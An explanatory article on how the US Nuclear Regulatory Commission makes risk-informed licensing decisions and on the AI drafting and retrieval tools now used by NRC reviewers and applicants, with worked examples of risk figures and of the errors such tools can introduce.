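# AI-assisted nuclear regulation: risk-informed decisions and accountable human judgement

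## How a nuclear regulator makes a risk-informed decision

A nuclear regulator is a public body that licenses reactors and fuel facilities, inspects them while they operate, and can fine their owners or shut them down. In the United States this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where up to five commissioners oversee a staff of engineers, risk analysts, lawyers and inspectors. Much of the staff's work is reading the analyses that companies submit when they want a licence or a change to one, which may run to thousands of pages. Staff members question each analysis, check parts of it, and write down why they accept or refuse it.

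The NRC has started to give those staff members AI tools. Its web page *Licensing Efficiencies* (December 2025) describes reviewers using Microsoft's Copilot Chat to look for precedents and compare documents, and a pilot of the agency's own generative tool on an application for a new enrichment plant. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the agency's main guidance on weighing risk, is older than these tools. Under it, staff base their decisions on their "independent judgment and review of the entire application".

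If an AI tool shapes what a reviewer reads and writes, the sense in which the reviewer still decides depends on what deciding involves. In nuclear licensing, signing the decision is the smallest part of that work.

### The path of one application

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a power company tests a valve in its emergency cooling system every three months and wants to test it once a year instead. The three-month interval is set in the plant's technical specifications, the part of the licence that fixes operating limits and test schedules, so the company needs a licence amendment.

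The company and the NRC often talk before the company submits an application. Slides by the NRC (2019) recommend a public meeting before any complex request, so that staff can raise concerns while the company can still address them in the application. A company officer then signs the application under oath, and it goes on the docket, the official record of the proceeding. A project manager in the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation takes charge of it, following the office instruction *License Amendment Review Procedures*.

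The acceptance review comes next, and it determines only whether the application holds enough information for a full review to begin. Staff found enough in the utility Ameren's 2023 request for an amendment for its Callaway plant in Missouri. They estimated about 1,000 hours of work, plus 400 for related exemptions, according to the Fulton Sun's *Ameren requests amendment for Callaway Nuclear Plant*. The project manager normally signs the letter telling the company the result. The NRC also publishes a notice offering outsiders a chance to request a hearing.

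Specialists do the technical review. For the valve, one reviewer would know valves and another would know risk models. They compare the request with the regulations and with earlier approvals, and they may audit calculations kept in the company's own files. A reviewer who needs more information for the decision writes a request for additional information (RAI), a formal question that the company must answer on the docket. The reviewer's branch chief clears the question and the project manager sends it. Audits often lead to RAIs because a finding has to rest on documents in the record, which doesn't include calculations that a reviewer only looked at during an audit.

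The reviewers then write the safety evaluation, which gives the regulator's finding on whether the request meets the safety requirements and the reasons for that finding. Delegations vary, but in a typical amendment the technical branch chiefs and an agency lawyer concur, a licensing branch chief signs the amendment, and the project manager signs the covering letter. NRC slides list the documents such a case can produce, from the acceptance letter to the notice of issuance.

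Approving a new reactor takes longer and involves more senior people. Under the traditional route, the company needs a construction permit and later an operating licence. The NRC says both decisions rest largely on its staff's detailed review. An outside panel of experts advises on the safety case, though Newsroom America reported in *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) that a November 2026 rule narrows the panel's role. The commissioners themselves normally decide on a construction permit before a senior official signs it.

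In both cases, the person who signs has not redone the engineering. The licensing branch chief trusts the safety evaluation. The reviewer who wrote it trusted much of the company's analysis and checked the rest as far as time allowed. Nuclear regulators were delegating judgement long before language models were available, and they have ways of keeping track of it. An AI summary adds another layer of delegation at the reviewer's level, where the reviewer works out what the application contains.

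The NRC also inspects the plants it licenses. Its inspectors work full time at each operating plant, and visiting teams examine particular subjects such as fire protection or design changes. When an inspector finds that a company has fallen short, staff rate the finding's importance to safety in a procedure called significance determination. The rating determines how much extra inspection follows. The NRC can respond to violations with notices, fines and orders. Inspectors also rely on the licensing record, because they check the plant against the commitments the company made to get its licence.

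### What a probabilistic risk assessment calculates

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) models the ways a plant could have an accident and estimates how often each would occur. Analysts start with initiating events, such as a pipe break or a loss of outside power, and estimate the frequency of each. For each event, they draw a tree of what could happen next, with branches for whether the reactor shuts down, whether emergency cooling starts and whether it keeps running. They then break each failure into its possible causes, down to a valve that sticks or an operator who misreads a gauge, and give each cause a probability.

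The arithmetic is multiplication followed by addition. If a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the failures that must follow have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, that path contributes one accident in a million years. The sum over all paths that end in damage to the reactor core is the core damage frequency (CDF):

CDF = Σ (frequency of initiating event *i*) × (probability that event *i* leads to core damage)

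A second result, the large early release frequency (LERF), covers the accidents that matter most to people living nearby. The NRC defines it as the frequency of accidents that cause a rapid, unmitigated release from the containment building before evacuation or other protective measures take effect, so that early health effects are possible.

In 1986 the Commission set safety goals under which a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the other risks that people around it face. CDF serves as a proxy for the risk of later cancer deaths, and LERF for the risk of deaths soon after an accident, because both are easier to compute than the risks themselves. A company may calculate the health effects directly, but it would then also have to model weather, evacuation and dose, and defend that modelling.

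### From WASH-1400 to "risk-informed"

US nuclear regulation was deterministic for its first decades. Regulators listed the accidents that a plant had to survive and prescribed cautious assumptions for analysing them, without calculating how likely any of them was. In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of US reactors, the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400. The study found that small pipe breaks and human errors contributed more to risk than the giant pipe break on which much of the regulation had focused.

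The study's PRA was useful for showing which kinds of accident deserved attention, but its estimate of total risk could not be trusted. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty of its results. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. Two months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. It was a small loss of coolant made worse by human error, the kind of accident that the study had ranked high.

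The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and was finalized in 1990. Its analysts used formal expert panels where data were lacking, and they published ranges of results, whereas WASH-1400 had been criticized for false precision. In 1995 the Commission adopted a policy of using PRA more widely to complement the deterministic rules. The NRC's *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998) announced the first version of the guide that staff still use for plant changes. A 1999 Commission white paper defined the terms "risk-based" and "risk-informed". A risk-based decision rests only on the calculated number, an approach the Commission declined to endorse. In a risk-informed decision, officials weigh that number together with engineering principles and judgement.

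The technical reason for this choice is that a PRA leaves out some contributions to risk. The NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Analysts may not know a failure rate exactly, which they can handle with probability distributions. They may disagree about how to model something, such as human performance, and can then run the calculation with each model. Neither method works for the third kind, incompleteness, because analysts cannot estimate the size of a contribution they have not analysed. The NRC's example is the effect of how well an organisation runs its plant, which no accepted method can convert into a frequency.

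The NRC acknowledges in the same guide that it could in theory allow larger risk increases and drop every requirement not strictly needed for adequate protection. It rejected that approach because of the uncertainties and because new safety issues kept turning up even in a mature industry.

### Regulatory Guide 1.174 and its numbers

The guide in question is Regulatory Guide 1.174. Revision 3, of January 2018, is the version that the agency cites in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposal of July 2026. It applies to changes at light-water reactors, the type that makes up the operating US fleet, and companies may use other methods if they can justify them. A proposed change should satisfy five principles:

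1. It meets the current regulations, unless the company is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defence in depth, the practice of providing successive protections in case one of them fails.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins, meaning the distance between what equipment must withstand and what it can withstand.
4. Any increase in risk is small and in keeping with the Commission's safety goals.
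5. The company monitors the effects afterwards.

Only the fourth principle has numerical guidelines. Staff compare the change in each frequency (ΔCDF and ΔLERF) with the values below, which are all per reactor per year. A request must pass on both.

| Increase | ΔCDF | ΔLERF | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | below 1 in a million | below 1 in 10 million | Staff consider it, normally without a calculation of the plant's total |
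| Small | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Staff consider it only if total CDF is below 1 in 10,000 and total LERF below 1 in 100,000 |
| Larger | above 1 in 100,000 | above 1 in a million | Staff would not normally consider it |

These limits are flexible. The NRC calls the lines between the regions "intentionally blurry", and a company whose result exceeds a limit may argue that its model is too pessimistic or that the change has benefits the model cannot quantify. NRC staff examine a result more closely the nearer it is to a line. Staff and the company must also track successive changes, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

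The guideline boundaries are flexible, with one exception. Some companies hold approvals that let them make certain changes without asking the NRC each time. For these changes, a result above the guideline fails and the company has to bring the change to the regulator, because only NRC staff have the discretion to treat the boundary as flexible.

### Three in a million

Back to the valve. Suppose the plant's CDF is 2 in 100,000 per year, and suppose that valves of this type develop a hidden fault about once in 25 years, a rate of 0.04 per year. A hidden fault stays until the next test finds it, so on average a faulty valve has been out of order for half the test interval. The chance that the valve is broken at a random moment is therefore about the fault rate times half the interval:

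- tested every three months: 0.04 × 0.125 = 0.005
- tested once a year: 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02

The difference is 0.015. If accidents in which only this valve can prevent core damage occur with a frequency of 2 in 10,000 per year, the change adds 0.015 × 0.0002, or 3 in a million per year, to the plant's CDF. The CDF rises from 20 to 23 in a million per year, or from one core damage accident in 50,000 years of operation to one in about 43,000.

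That increase is small under the guideline because it lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 and the total stays well below 1 in 10,000. If one in twenty of the added accidents led to a large early release, ΔLERF would be 1.5 in 10 million, which is also small provided the plant's total LERF is under the limit for LERF. In a risk-based system, these results would be enough for the company to get its amendment.

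A risk-informed reviewer still has most of the work to do, starting with checking the 0.04. Someone calculated that figure by counting faults in test records, and had to decide whether to count a valve that opened slowly and that a technician then adjusted. The request's classification depends on how that person read the maintenance log. If the true rate is one fault in seven years, the increase is just above 1 in 100,000, and the request falls in the region that staff would not normally consider.

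For defence in depth, the reviewer also checks whether a second valve of the same make is on the same new schedule. If so, one bad batch of grease could disable both, and a year could pass before anyone knew. The reviewer also checks whether the company's argument depends on an operator opening the valve by hand. The NRC prefers engineered protection to procedures that people must carry out, and it wants the company to show that it does not rely on such procedures excessively. For safety margins, the reviewer looks at the plant's accident analysis, which assumes that the valve opens within a set number of seconds. A valve can slow towards that limit without failing any test, so the reviewer has to judge whether twelve months of slowing would still leave enough margin.

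Monitoring this valve alone would tell the company very little. If the valve averages one fault in 25 years, it has about an 82 percent chance of showing no fault in the first five years. If it averages one fault in seven years, the rate that would have ruled out the request, it still has a 50 percent chance of showing none. A careful reviewer might ask the company to pool results from many similar valves, or to lengthen the interval in stages, but would have to think of this without a formula from the guide.

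### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. It writes new sentences each time, so its text reads just as smoothly when it gives an incorrect failure rate.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits a collection of documents, such as the NRC's past safety evaluations, into passages and indexes them. When a reviewer asks a question, a search selects the passages that seem most relevant, and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations. The reviewer can check the cited pages, which makes the answer better than an unsupported one, but this doesn't reveal what the search missed. For example, a reviewer who asks whether the NRC has ever approved yearly testing of a particular type of valve may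 get three correctly cited approvals. A fourth company may have withdrawn its request after hard questions from staff, so the search would find no final safety evaluation for it.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps. It might search the docket, run a calculation, compare the result with the application and draft an RAI, choosing each step based on the last. Agents can also send messages. Whoever sets up an agent can add a human checkpoint, a step that the agent cannot complete until an authorised person approves it.

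Anything these tools produce for a regulator is advisory output if it has no legal effect until an official adopts it. The official who adopts it is the accountable reviewer and answers for the finding, whatever tools were used. In the valve case, the paperwork would look the same with or without AI, so a reader of the safety evaluation could not tell whether the reviewer who accepted "one fault in 25 years" had gone through the test log or read a two-line summary of it. A reviewer who read only the summary has still made the decision in the legal sense. Whether that reviewer would have noticed the slow valve depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept machine advice instead of looking for evidence oneself.

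### Deadlines, fees and the 2026 rules

Reading test logs takes staff time, and the NRC is under orders to use less of it. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to speed up nuclear deployment. The Act required the NRC to add to its mission statement both efficiency and a commitment not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025) reports the result to Congress. Its guidance for staff still starts every decision from safety and security, lists risk-informed decision-making among the expectations, and adds timeliness and ambitious goals.

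President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 led the NRC to set deadlines of 18 months for new reactor reviews and 12 months for licence renewals. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General’s Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), the agency must also enforce the deadlines by capping the hourly fees it charges applicants, and must reorganise and reduce its staff, though the staff for new reactor licensing may grow. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates, so once an applicant's fees reach the cap, the agency must bear the cost of any further hours of review.

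The NRC reports that its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the planned 27, and used 11 percent fewer resources than estimated. Staff now plan on at least 15 percent less time and effort per review, which would save about 210 hours, or five weeks of one person's work, on a job the size of Callaway's. They also draft the safety evaluation early and use the rest of the review to fill its gaps. This is sensible and keeps RAIs to the point, but it also means that a reviewer has a written provisional conclusion before the evidence is complete, and drafting is what a language model does fastest.

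The order also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, and some of the proposals would change how the agency uses risk in its decisions. The largest proposal came on 1 July 2026, with 17 measures over 553 pages, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The order called for final rules within 18 months, by late November 2026. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh told reporters in July that the Commission would probably take up the proposal around the end of the year or early in 2027.

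Draft NRC guidance would sort possible accidents mainly by how often the initiating event occurs. A plant's design would have to handle the more frequent accidents with its most strictly controlled equipment, while rarer ones would receive lighter treatment. This is the agency's attempt to supply the "determinate" thresholds that the order asked for. The thresholds would give applicants predictability, and some very rare events may drop out of the analysis as not credible. The approach is in tension with Regulatory Guide 1.174, which avoids sharp thresholds on the grounds that the models are not reliable enough to support them. The draft guidance allows some flexibility, since it also uses qualitative criteria and an applicant could argue for a different approach.

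Other proposals continue this trend. An April proposal would set up a risk-informed licensing route for microreactors, Acharya (2026) reported in *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*. A September proposal would grade earthquake requirements by risk, according to Hale (2026) in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*.

The July measure that most directly affects who decides concerns section 50.59 of the regulations, which lets a company alter its plant without NRC approval if the alteration raises the likelihood and consequences of an accident no more than minimally. In 1999 the Commission did not let companies use PRA results for that test. The July proposal would let them use ΔCDF and ΔLERF, together with defence in depth and safety margins. Guidance that the NRC (2026) issued in June already endorses an industry method for a risk-informed alternative. The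 agency, quoted in the Power Magazine article, says the deterministic basis of the licence stays in place. But if a change passed the test, no NRC reviewer would examine the calculation before the company made the change. An inspector might read it afterwards, as part of a sample.

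## AI tools for writing and reviewing licence applications

Changes that still need the NRC's approval go to reviewers who have had their own chatbot, SimplifAI, since August 2025. Employees who choose to use it type questions into an internal website and get answers based on NRC documents. An OpenAI model writes the answers, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Nicholas Buggs, the agency's chief enterprise architect, told FedScoop that his team had built background information into the tool, such as the agency's mission and its principles of good regulation, so that staff don't have to type it in each time.

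### What staff have and what they are testing

The NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, a public inventory last updated in January 2026, has four entries. It lists SimplifAI and Microsoft's Copilot as deployed. The other two entries are at an earlier stage: USAi, a federal service through which staff could use several companies' models, and trials of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini for Government for non-sensitive drafting and summarising. The NRC adds that AI does not replace professional judgement or legal interpretation.

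The NRC's AI inventory has only four entries, while the Justice Department lists 315 uses and the Department of Health and Human Services nearly 450. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, told FedScoop in March 2026 that her agency also has many uses but grouped them at a high level, and that most were still pilots. The grouping hides some important details. The inventory lists Copilot as a tool for routine administrative tasks and communication, but according to the NRC's own licensing page, reviewers use Copilot Chat to look for precedents, which is part of a technical review.

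In the *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* of September 2025, the NRC's chief AI officer, Flanders, wrote that the agency was using or developing AI for power uprates, licence renewals, environmental reviews, repeat reactor designs and first drafts of documents. Renewals suit a search tool because there are so many earlier cases to search, since the NRC has renewed the licences of 97 reactors and granted 13 second extensions. For a repeat design, the reviewer mostly needs to know what has changed since the last plant, and the danger lies in changes that the applicant thought too minor to point out.

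*NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) schedules a tool for acceptance reviews and pilots of AI agents for 2026. Acceptance reviews look like the safest place to start because they leave the technical questions for later, but a model can still report an uncertainty analysis as present when the section with that heading contains only two paragraphs of generalities. The applicant then learns of the problem months later through a request for additional information (RAI).

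The use of AI is furthest along for power uprates, which are licence amendments that let a reactor run at higher output. An uprate affects almost every system in the plant. In his slides *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, Nakanishi, an NRC branch chief, counts about 120 technical areas and 17 technical branches in one such review, which the agency wants to finish in under 12 months. His staff use versions of SimplifAI called Companions. Each has a standing instruction that sets its rules and goals, a collection of staff-selected documents, and a list of prepared prompts.

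The project manager's Companion summarises the application, prepares material for the kickoff meeting and checks whether required elements are present. More consequentially, one prompt has it sort every numbered technical section into one of three bins, using the criteria in the agency's guide to graded reviews, and explain each choice. A graded review puts less effort into the sections that matter less, so a section in the wrong bin may never get a close review. The explanations help because a project manager can disagree with a stated reason more easily than with a bare number.

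Technical reviewers have a second Companion, which Nakanishi's team was testing on current applications. It compares an application with precedents, checks it against past RAIs, extracts the relevant parts of the plant's licensing basis and supplies templates for the written evaluation. The team is also asking which RAIs are still necessary, a reasonable question that it can't answer with a tool that has learned from the old RAIs.

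The NRC presented its work in public twice in 2026. At a symposium on 12 March, Sall said that staff were comparing OpenAI and Google models on public data, and companies and national laboratories described their own tools, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. For a workshop on 15 September the NRC (2026) promised demonstrations of internal uses. Its later summary, in the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), records that participants discussed uses that streamline the agency's operations, and gives no figures for accuracy or time saved. (The title follows an executive order of 29 September, under which the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. Both terms refer to the same technology.)

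### One question, from prompt to safety evaluation

Suppose a company wants to raise the power of a boiling-water reactor. After an accident, the pool that supplies the emergency pumps would then be hotter. Water near its boiling point can form vapour bubbles at a pump's inlet, causing the pump to lose flow. Pressure inside the containment building suppresses the bubbles, so the company's analysis counts on that pressure for 30 hours. A careful reviewer worries about defence in depth, because a leak in the containment could now disable the pumps as well.

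The reviewer asks the Companion when the NRC has accepted such an analysis, and on what conditions.

The wording of a question can introduce an error. For example, "When has the NRC accepted this?" leaves out refusals and withdrawn requests. Prepared prompts help because someone has thought about the wording in advance, but a flaw in one recurs in every review that uses it, whereas a reviewer's own badly worded question would affect only one case.

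Next, the software retrieves passages. In a common design, it converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way and returns the few passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Older NRC documents use the term "containment overpressure" and newer ones use "containment accident pressure", so a search for one term may rank passages containing the other too low. The software may also split a document so that it retrieves an approval on page 40 without the condition on page 43. A superseded guide from the 1990s can match the question as closely as its replacement does, because similarity of meaning does not show which guide is in force.

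The standard measure for missed passages is recall:

recall = relevant passages retrieved ÷ relevant passages in the collection

If twelve passages are relevant to a question and the search returns nine of them, recall is 75 percent. The reviewer sees those nine and has no sign that three are missing. To measure recall, an expert has to find all the relevant passages by searching the collection by hand for at least a sample of questions.

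Nakanishi's answer to these problems is to have staff choose the documents in advance, and he promises that the agency will not skip this curation. Sall told MeriTalk in August 2026 that agencies need stronger data foundations and clearly documented processes for the next phase of AI. Curation should remove most superseded guidance, but it also gives the curator influence that is easy to overlook, because any document they leave out will be missing from every reviewer's answers.

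When the model writes, it may invent a citation, though it does this less often when given source passages, and a reviewer who tries to open the document finds out at once. It takes longer to catch a real document cited for something it doesn't support. Omitted qualifications are probably worse. Suppose the NRC once accepted eight hours of reliance on containment pressure for pumps that the manufacturer had tested at low inlet pressure. The summary "staff accepted reliance on containment pressure" would be accurate, but it would mislead a reviewer assessing 30 hours of reliance and untested pumps.

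When checking the draft, the reviewer can catch invented citations by opening the cited pages, and reading a few pages on either side should recover any conditions the draft left out. To find a passage the tool missed, the reviewer has to search again with a different method or remember a plant where the same argument failed.

The material that survives goes into the safety evaluation, where another error can occur. An application may state that the pumps will run for 30 hours without damage. The evaluation must introduce that claim with either "the licensee stated" or "the staff finds", and the staff need their own grounds for a finding. A model editing the prose can replace one phrase with the other. The finished evaluation then enters ADAMS, the NRC's document system, where a later reviewer may find it when searching for precedents. After three or four rounds of reuse, an unsupported claim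 could look like settled practice.

There is no public record of how often this happens with nuclear documents. Neither Nakanishi's lessons learned nor the inventory includes an error rate. A hypothetical example shows why a rate would be useful. If each of the 120 technical areas in an uprate review contained 25 checkable statements from the tool, the review would contain 3,000. A tool that was right 99 percent of the time would leave 30 wrong statements. One that was right 99.9 percent of the time would leave three, which reviewers could find if they knew how many there were and kept looking.

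### Has AI taken months off reviews?

Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reported that Sall said in June 2026 that AI was shortening review timelines. Graham also describes the agency as still testing how far automated tools can improve its work. Measuring the months saved requires a set of reviews and something to compare them with. The NRC publishes planned and actual durations for its recent large reviews. The last column below, calculated from the NRC's figures, compares staff effort per month with the plan.

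| Review | Planned | Actual | Effort under estimate | Effort per month against plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1, construction permit | 21 months | 18 months | 6% | 10% higher |
| Kairos Hermes 2, construction permit | 14 months | 10 months | 43% | 20% lower |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor, construction permit | 22 months | 21 months | 13% | 9% lower |
| NuScale US460, design approval | 24 months | 22 months | 8% | level |
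| TerraPower Kemmerer 1, construction permit | 27 months | 18 months | 11% | a third higher |

SimplifAI can't explain why the reviews in the first four rows finished a combined ten months early, because the chatbot didn't launch until August 2025. Kairos and Abilene Christian University had their permits by the end of 2024, and NuScale got its approval in May 2025, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that works for faster licensing of advanced reactors.

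TerraPower is the more interesting case because its review took nine months less than planned and overlapped with SimplifAI's availability. The review began in the spring of 2024 and staff finished it in December 2025, so they had the tool for roughly the last four months. The NRC also lists a six-month acceleration of this review among the schedule changes it made to reflect the deadlines in Executive Order 14300. The effort figures also suggest that the schedule change explains the saving. A tool that spares reviewers reading time should mainly reduce the hours worked, but duration fell by a third while total effort fell by only 11 percent, so the agency put about a third more work into each month than it had planned.

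The Hermes 2 review shows the opposite pattern, with a 43 percent saving in effort. Hermes 2 is a two-unit version of Hermes 1 from the same company, so staff could reuse much of what they had just written. Flanders wants AI for this kind of repeat review. When the NRC reports savings on the next such review, it will have to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of having already reviewed nearly the same reactor.

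The NRC introduced AI alongside other changes to its reviews. Its *Efficiency in Action*, a set of slides from March 2026, lists AI as one of seven measures, along with graded reviews, better scheduling and work with applicants before they apply. The agency had shortened its standard schedules in May 2025, and now aims to complete acceptance letters and draft evaluations earlier. In December 2025, NRC staff and the industry discussed further ways to streamline reviews of power uprates, where SimplifAI was on trial. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, summarised the discussion in *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*. In Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026), government and industry experts linked the faster pace to federal efforts to speed up nuclear development.

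More has changed since. A new licensing framework for advanced reactors took effect in April 2026, the NRC reorganised itself on 15 June, and fixed fee caps followed on 1 October, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). Chairman Ho Nieh expects the rule changes to continue "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). A simple comparison of reviews before and after SimplifAI will therefore mean little for some time.

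Sall may still be right about particular cases. Faster searches and drafts could have saved weeks on an amendment that staff began and finished in 2026, and perhaps months if the search replaced a long exchange of RAIs. But the large reviews in the published record don't show such savings. The NRC could settle the matter cheaply within its uprate programme. Each review covers about 120 technical areas, so the NRC could give the Companion to some reviewers but not others, then compare hours worked, RAIs sent and errors found later.

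### A chapter in a day

Applicants have a stronger motive to use AI than reviewers do, because they write more. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that Gordian, an AI tool from Everstar, had produced a 208-page document for an NRC licence application in one day, a job that takes a team of people four to six weeks. Idaho National Laboratory, Argonne National Laboratory and Microsoft also took part.

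The task was to convert the department's safety documents into the kind the NRC uses, because the department authorises demonstration reactors through its own process. The team gave Gordian three safety analyses written by human experts: a preliminary one for a generic high-temperature gas reactor, one for the Idaho site, and one for a facility that will house microreactor experiments. Gordian could also search ADAMS and the federal regulations. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* calls the 208-page product a licence application, but Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) identifies it as chapter 5, which is one of many chapters in a full application.

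Gordian uses retrieval-augmented generation, along with instructions that experts wrote for each step of the drafting, which the team calls skill modules. These modules map the source material to NRC requirements, specify what each section must contain, forbid statements without a citation and add self-checks. The one-day figure excludes the considerable expert work that went into them. If the modules work for the next reactor too, that work will be spread over many documents.

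A subject-matter expert reviewed the result and found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", according to a department spokesperson. Revision 0 is an engineer's term for a first complete issue, which colleagues then mark up. That is impressive for a day's work, but the one day and the four to six weeks may not bring the document to the same stage. If an engineer spent half an hour checking each page, the 208 pages would take 104 hours, or 13 working days. The saving would still be large, since one person would do in under three weeks what a team does in four to six.

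Gordian also flagged missing, derived and inconsistent information in its sources. The spokesperson considered this an advantage because several rounds of human review can miss such problems, and said the output had gaps because the inputs were preliminary. Both points are reasonable. But the department's announcement calls the tool's identification of gaps comprehensive. Checking that claim would require an independent list of the gaps to compare with Gordian's, and the announcement doesn't mention one.

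Gordian's most instructive weakness was its trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. Suppose the valve from the earlier example normally opens in six to eight seconds, while the accident analysis allows twelve. Both figures appear in the source documents, in seconds, near the valve's name. If the draft gives twelve as the top of the normal range, a valve that has slowed to eleven seconds looks healthy, even though little safety margin is left and nobody decided to give it up. If the draft gives eight as the safety limit, the plant may have to shut down over a harmless delay. A citation check would miss either error, because the cited page does contain the number.

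This fits badly with the department's statement that Gordian's output is "computed and verified, not inferred". The tool may well compute some values, but it needed refinement in identifying what a number is for, which requires understanding the sentence around it. The team plans to add a separate reviewing agent to compare drafts with NRC guidance, and a rubric for grading Gordian's performance. It also wants to run a pilot on approved safety documents in a secure environment, since this first test used open documents. The department cites a study projecting that AI could cut both drafting and regulatory review by up to 50 percent, but one preliminary chapter is weak evidence for or against that projection.

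### When applicant and regulator search the same library

Other companies are already pursuing AI tools. The Nuclear Energy Institute has a six-month pilot of a compliance check that collects the requirements for an application and assesses how well a document addresses each one (NEI, 2025). In *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, Austin (2026) described a shared industry assistant that also uses retrieval-augmented generation, and noted that all his screenshots showed unverified output. By October, the operators of most of the 94 US reactors had accepted an offer to bring AI into their operations, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

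Atomic Canyon, the Californian company that built the assistant, also has an agreement with a national laboratory to automate parts of licensing reviews, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025). Gordian searches ADAMS, and SimplifAI also answers from NRC documents. An applicant's draft and the regulator's check on it can therefore draw on the same collection of documents, and perhaps on similar models.

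Nuclear engineers already have a way to think about this, from cases like the two valves with the same bad grease. Analysts often correct their risk models with a beta factor, β, the share of failures that strike both components at once. The same correction works for two checks on a document. If each check misses an error with probability *p*, then

probability that both miss it = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

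Suppose the applicant's check and the NRC's check each miss one error in ten. If the checks are fully independent (β = 0), one error in 100 gets past both. If half of the misses have a shared cause (β = 0.5), the fraction that gets past both is 0.05 + 0.0025, or about one in 19. That is about five times as many errors, although each check still misses one in ten.

The applicant's and the NRC's AI tools can make the same errors for several reasons. If both retrieve an old safety evaluation that contains a mistake, the mistake reaches both the application and the review. Both searches may miss a passage that uses outdated vocabulary. Two models with similar training could misread an awkward sentence in the same way, for example by taking a limit for a range. An applicant who runs a compliance check will also revise the document until it passes, so the errors that remain are the ones this sort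 of check can't detect. If the NRC then runs a similar check at acceptance, its staff will learn very little from a pass.

Human experts have always shared sources too. NRC reviewers and company engineers read the same guides and often attended the same universities, and some have worked on both sides, so β was never zero. But people who read the same guide have different experiences to draw on. A reviewer who has seen a seized pump will ask about inlet pressure even if it isn't in the guide.

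Engineers guard against common-cause failures by using diverse systems. If the NRC adopts USAi, it could put the same question to several companies' models, which would reduce errors specific to one model. This would not help if a passage were missing from the document collection. To find such a gap, a reviewer has to go outside the documents, by doing a separate calculation or sending an RAI that asks for the original test log. Direct exchanges between the applicant's and the NRC's agents would make the two sides' work even less independent.

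### Who validates

Supporters and critics of these tools disagree less about the technology than one might expect. The Energy Department's formula is "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Speaking about the NRC's tools at the March symposium, Buggs similarly said that specialists are "always validating". After a workshop on the NRC's culture, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) made the more modest recommendation that leaders let staff share learning tools for risk-informed licensing, including through AI. On this view, the tools take over searching and formatting, which gives engineers more time for engineering.

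In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue that writing the safety case is part of the safety work. They say engineers find what they have overlooked when they have to explain in writing why a design is safe, so a company that generates the text with AI can miss those oversights and still submit a document that looks finished. They also warn that errors in generated text can be small and plausible but still serious.

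The Everstar test partly supports both sides. Gordian converted an analysis that experts had already thought through, so the objection is weaker there than it would be for a new design with no prior analysis. Much of an application is also description, such as the geology of a site, and retyping that does not reveal hazards. But the trouble with limits and ranges is the kind of small, plausible error that the critics have in mind. An engineer who had worked out the twelve-second limit would be unlikely to mistake it for normal operation.

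The Union of Concerned Scientists objects to the pace of reviews, whether or not they use AI. When NRC staff finished the TerraPower review, Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the organisation, argued that they could have met the deadline only by setting hard safety questions aside or leaving them for the operating licence. One of his examples was the reactor's lack of a conventional containment structure, which a company could hardly add once construction was under way. The NRC holds that a construction permit doesn't settle the final design, and that TerraPower can't operate the plant without a second approval. That is legally correct, but it doesn't fully answer Lyman's point about containment, because some choices become very expensive to reverse after the concrete is in place.

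Much depends on how the NRC uses the saved hours. If a search that took two days now takes two hours, the reviewer could spend the extra time on the pump curves, or the agency could cut it from the estimate. Supporters assume the first, but the agency's time targets and fee caps encourage the second.

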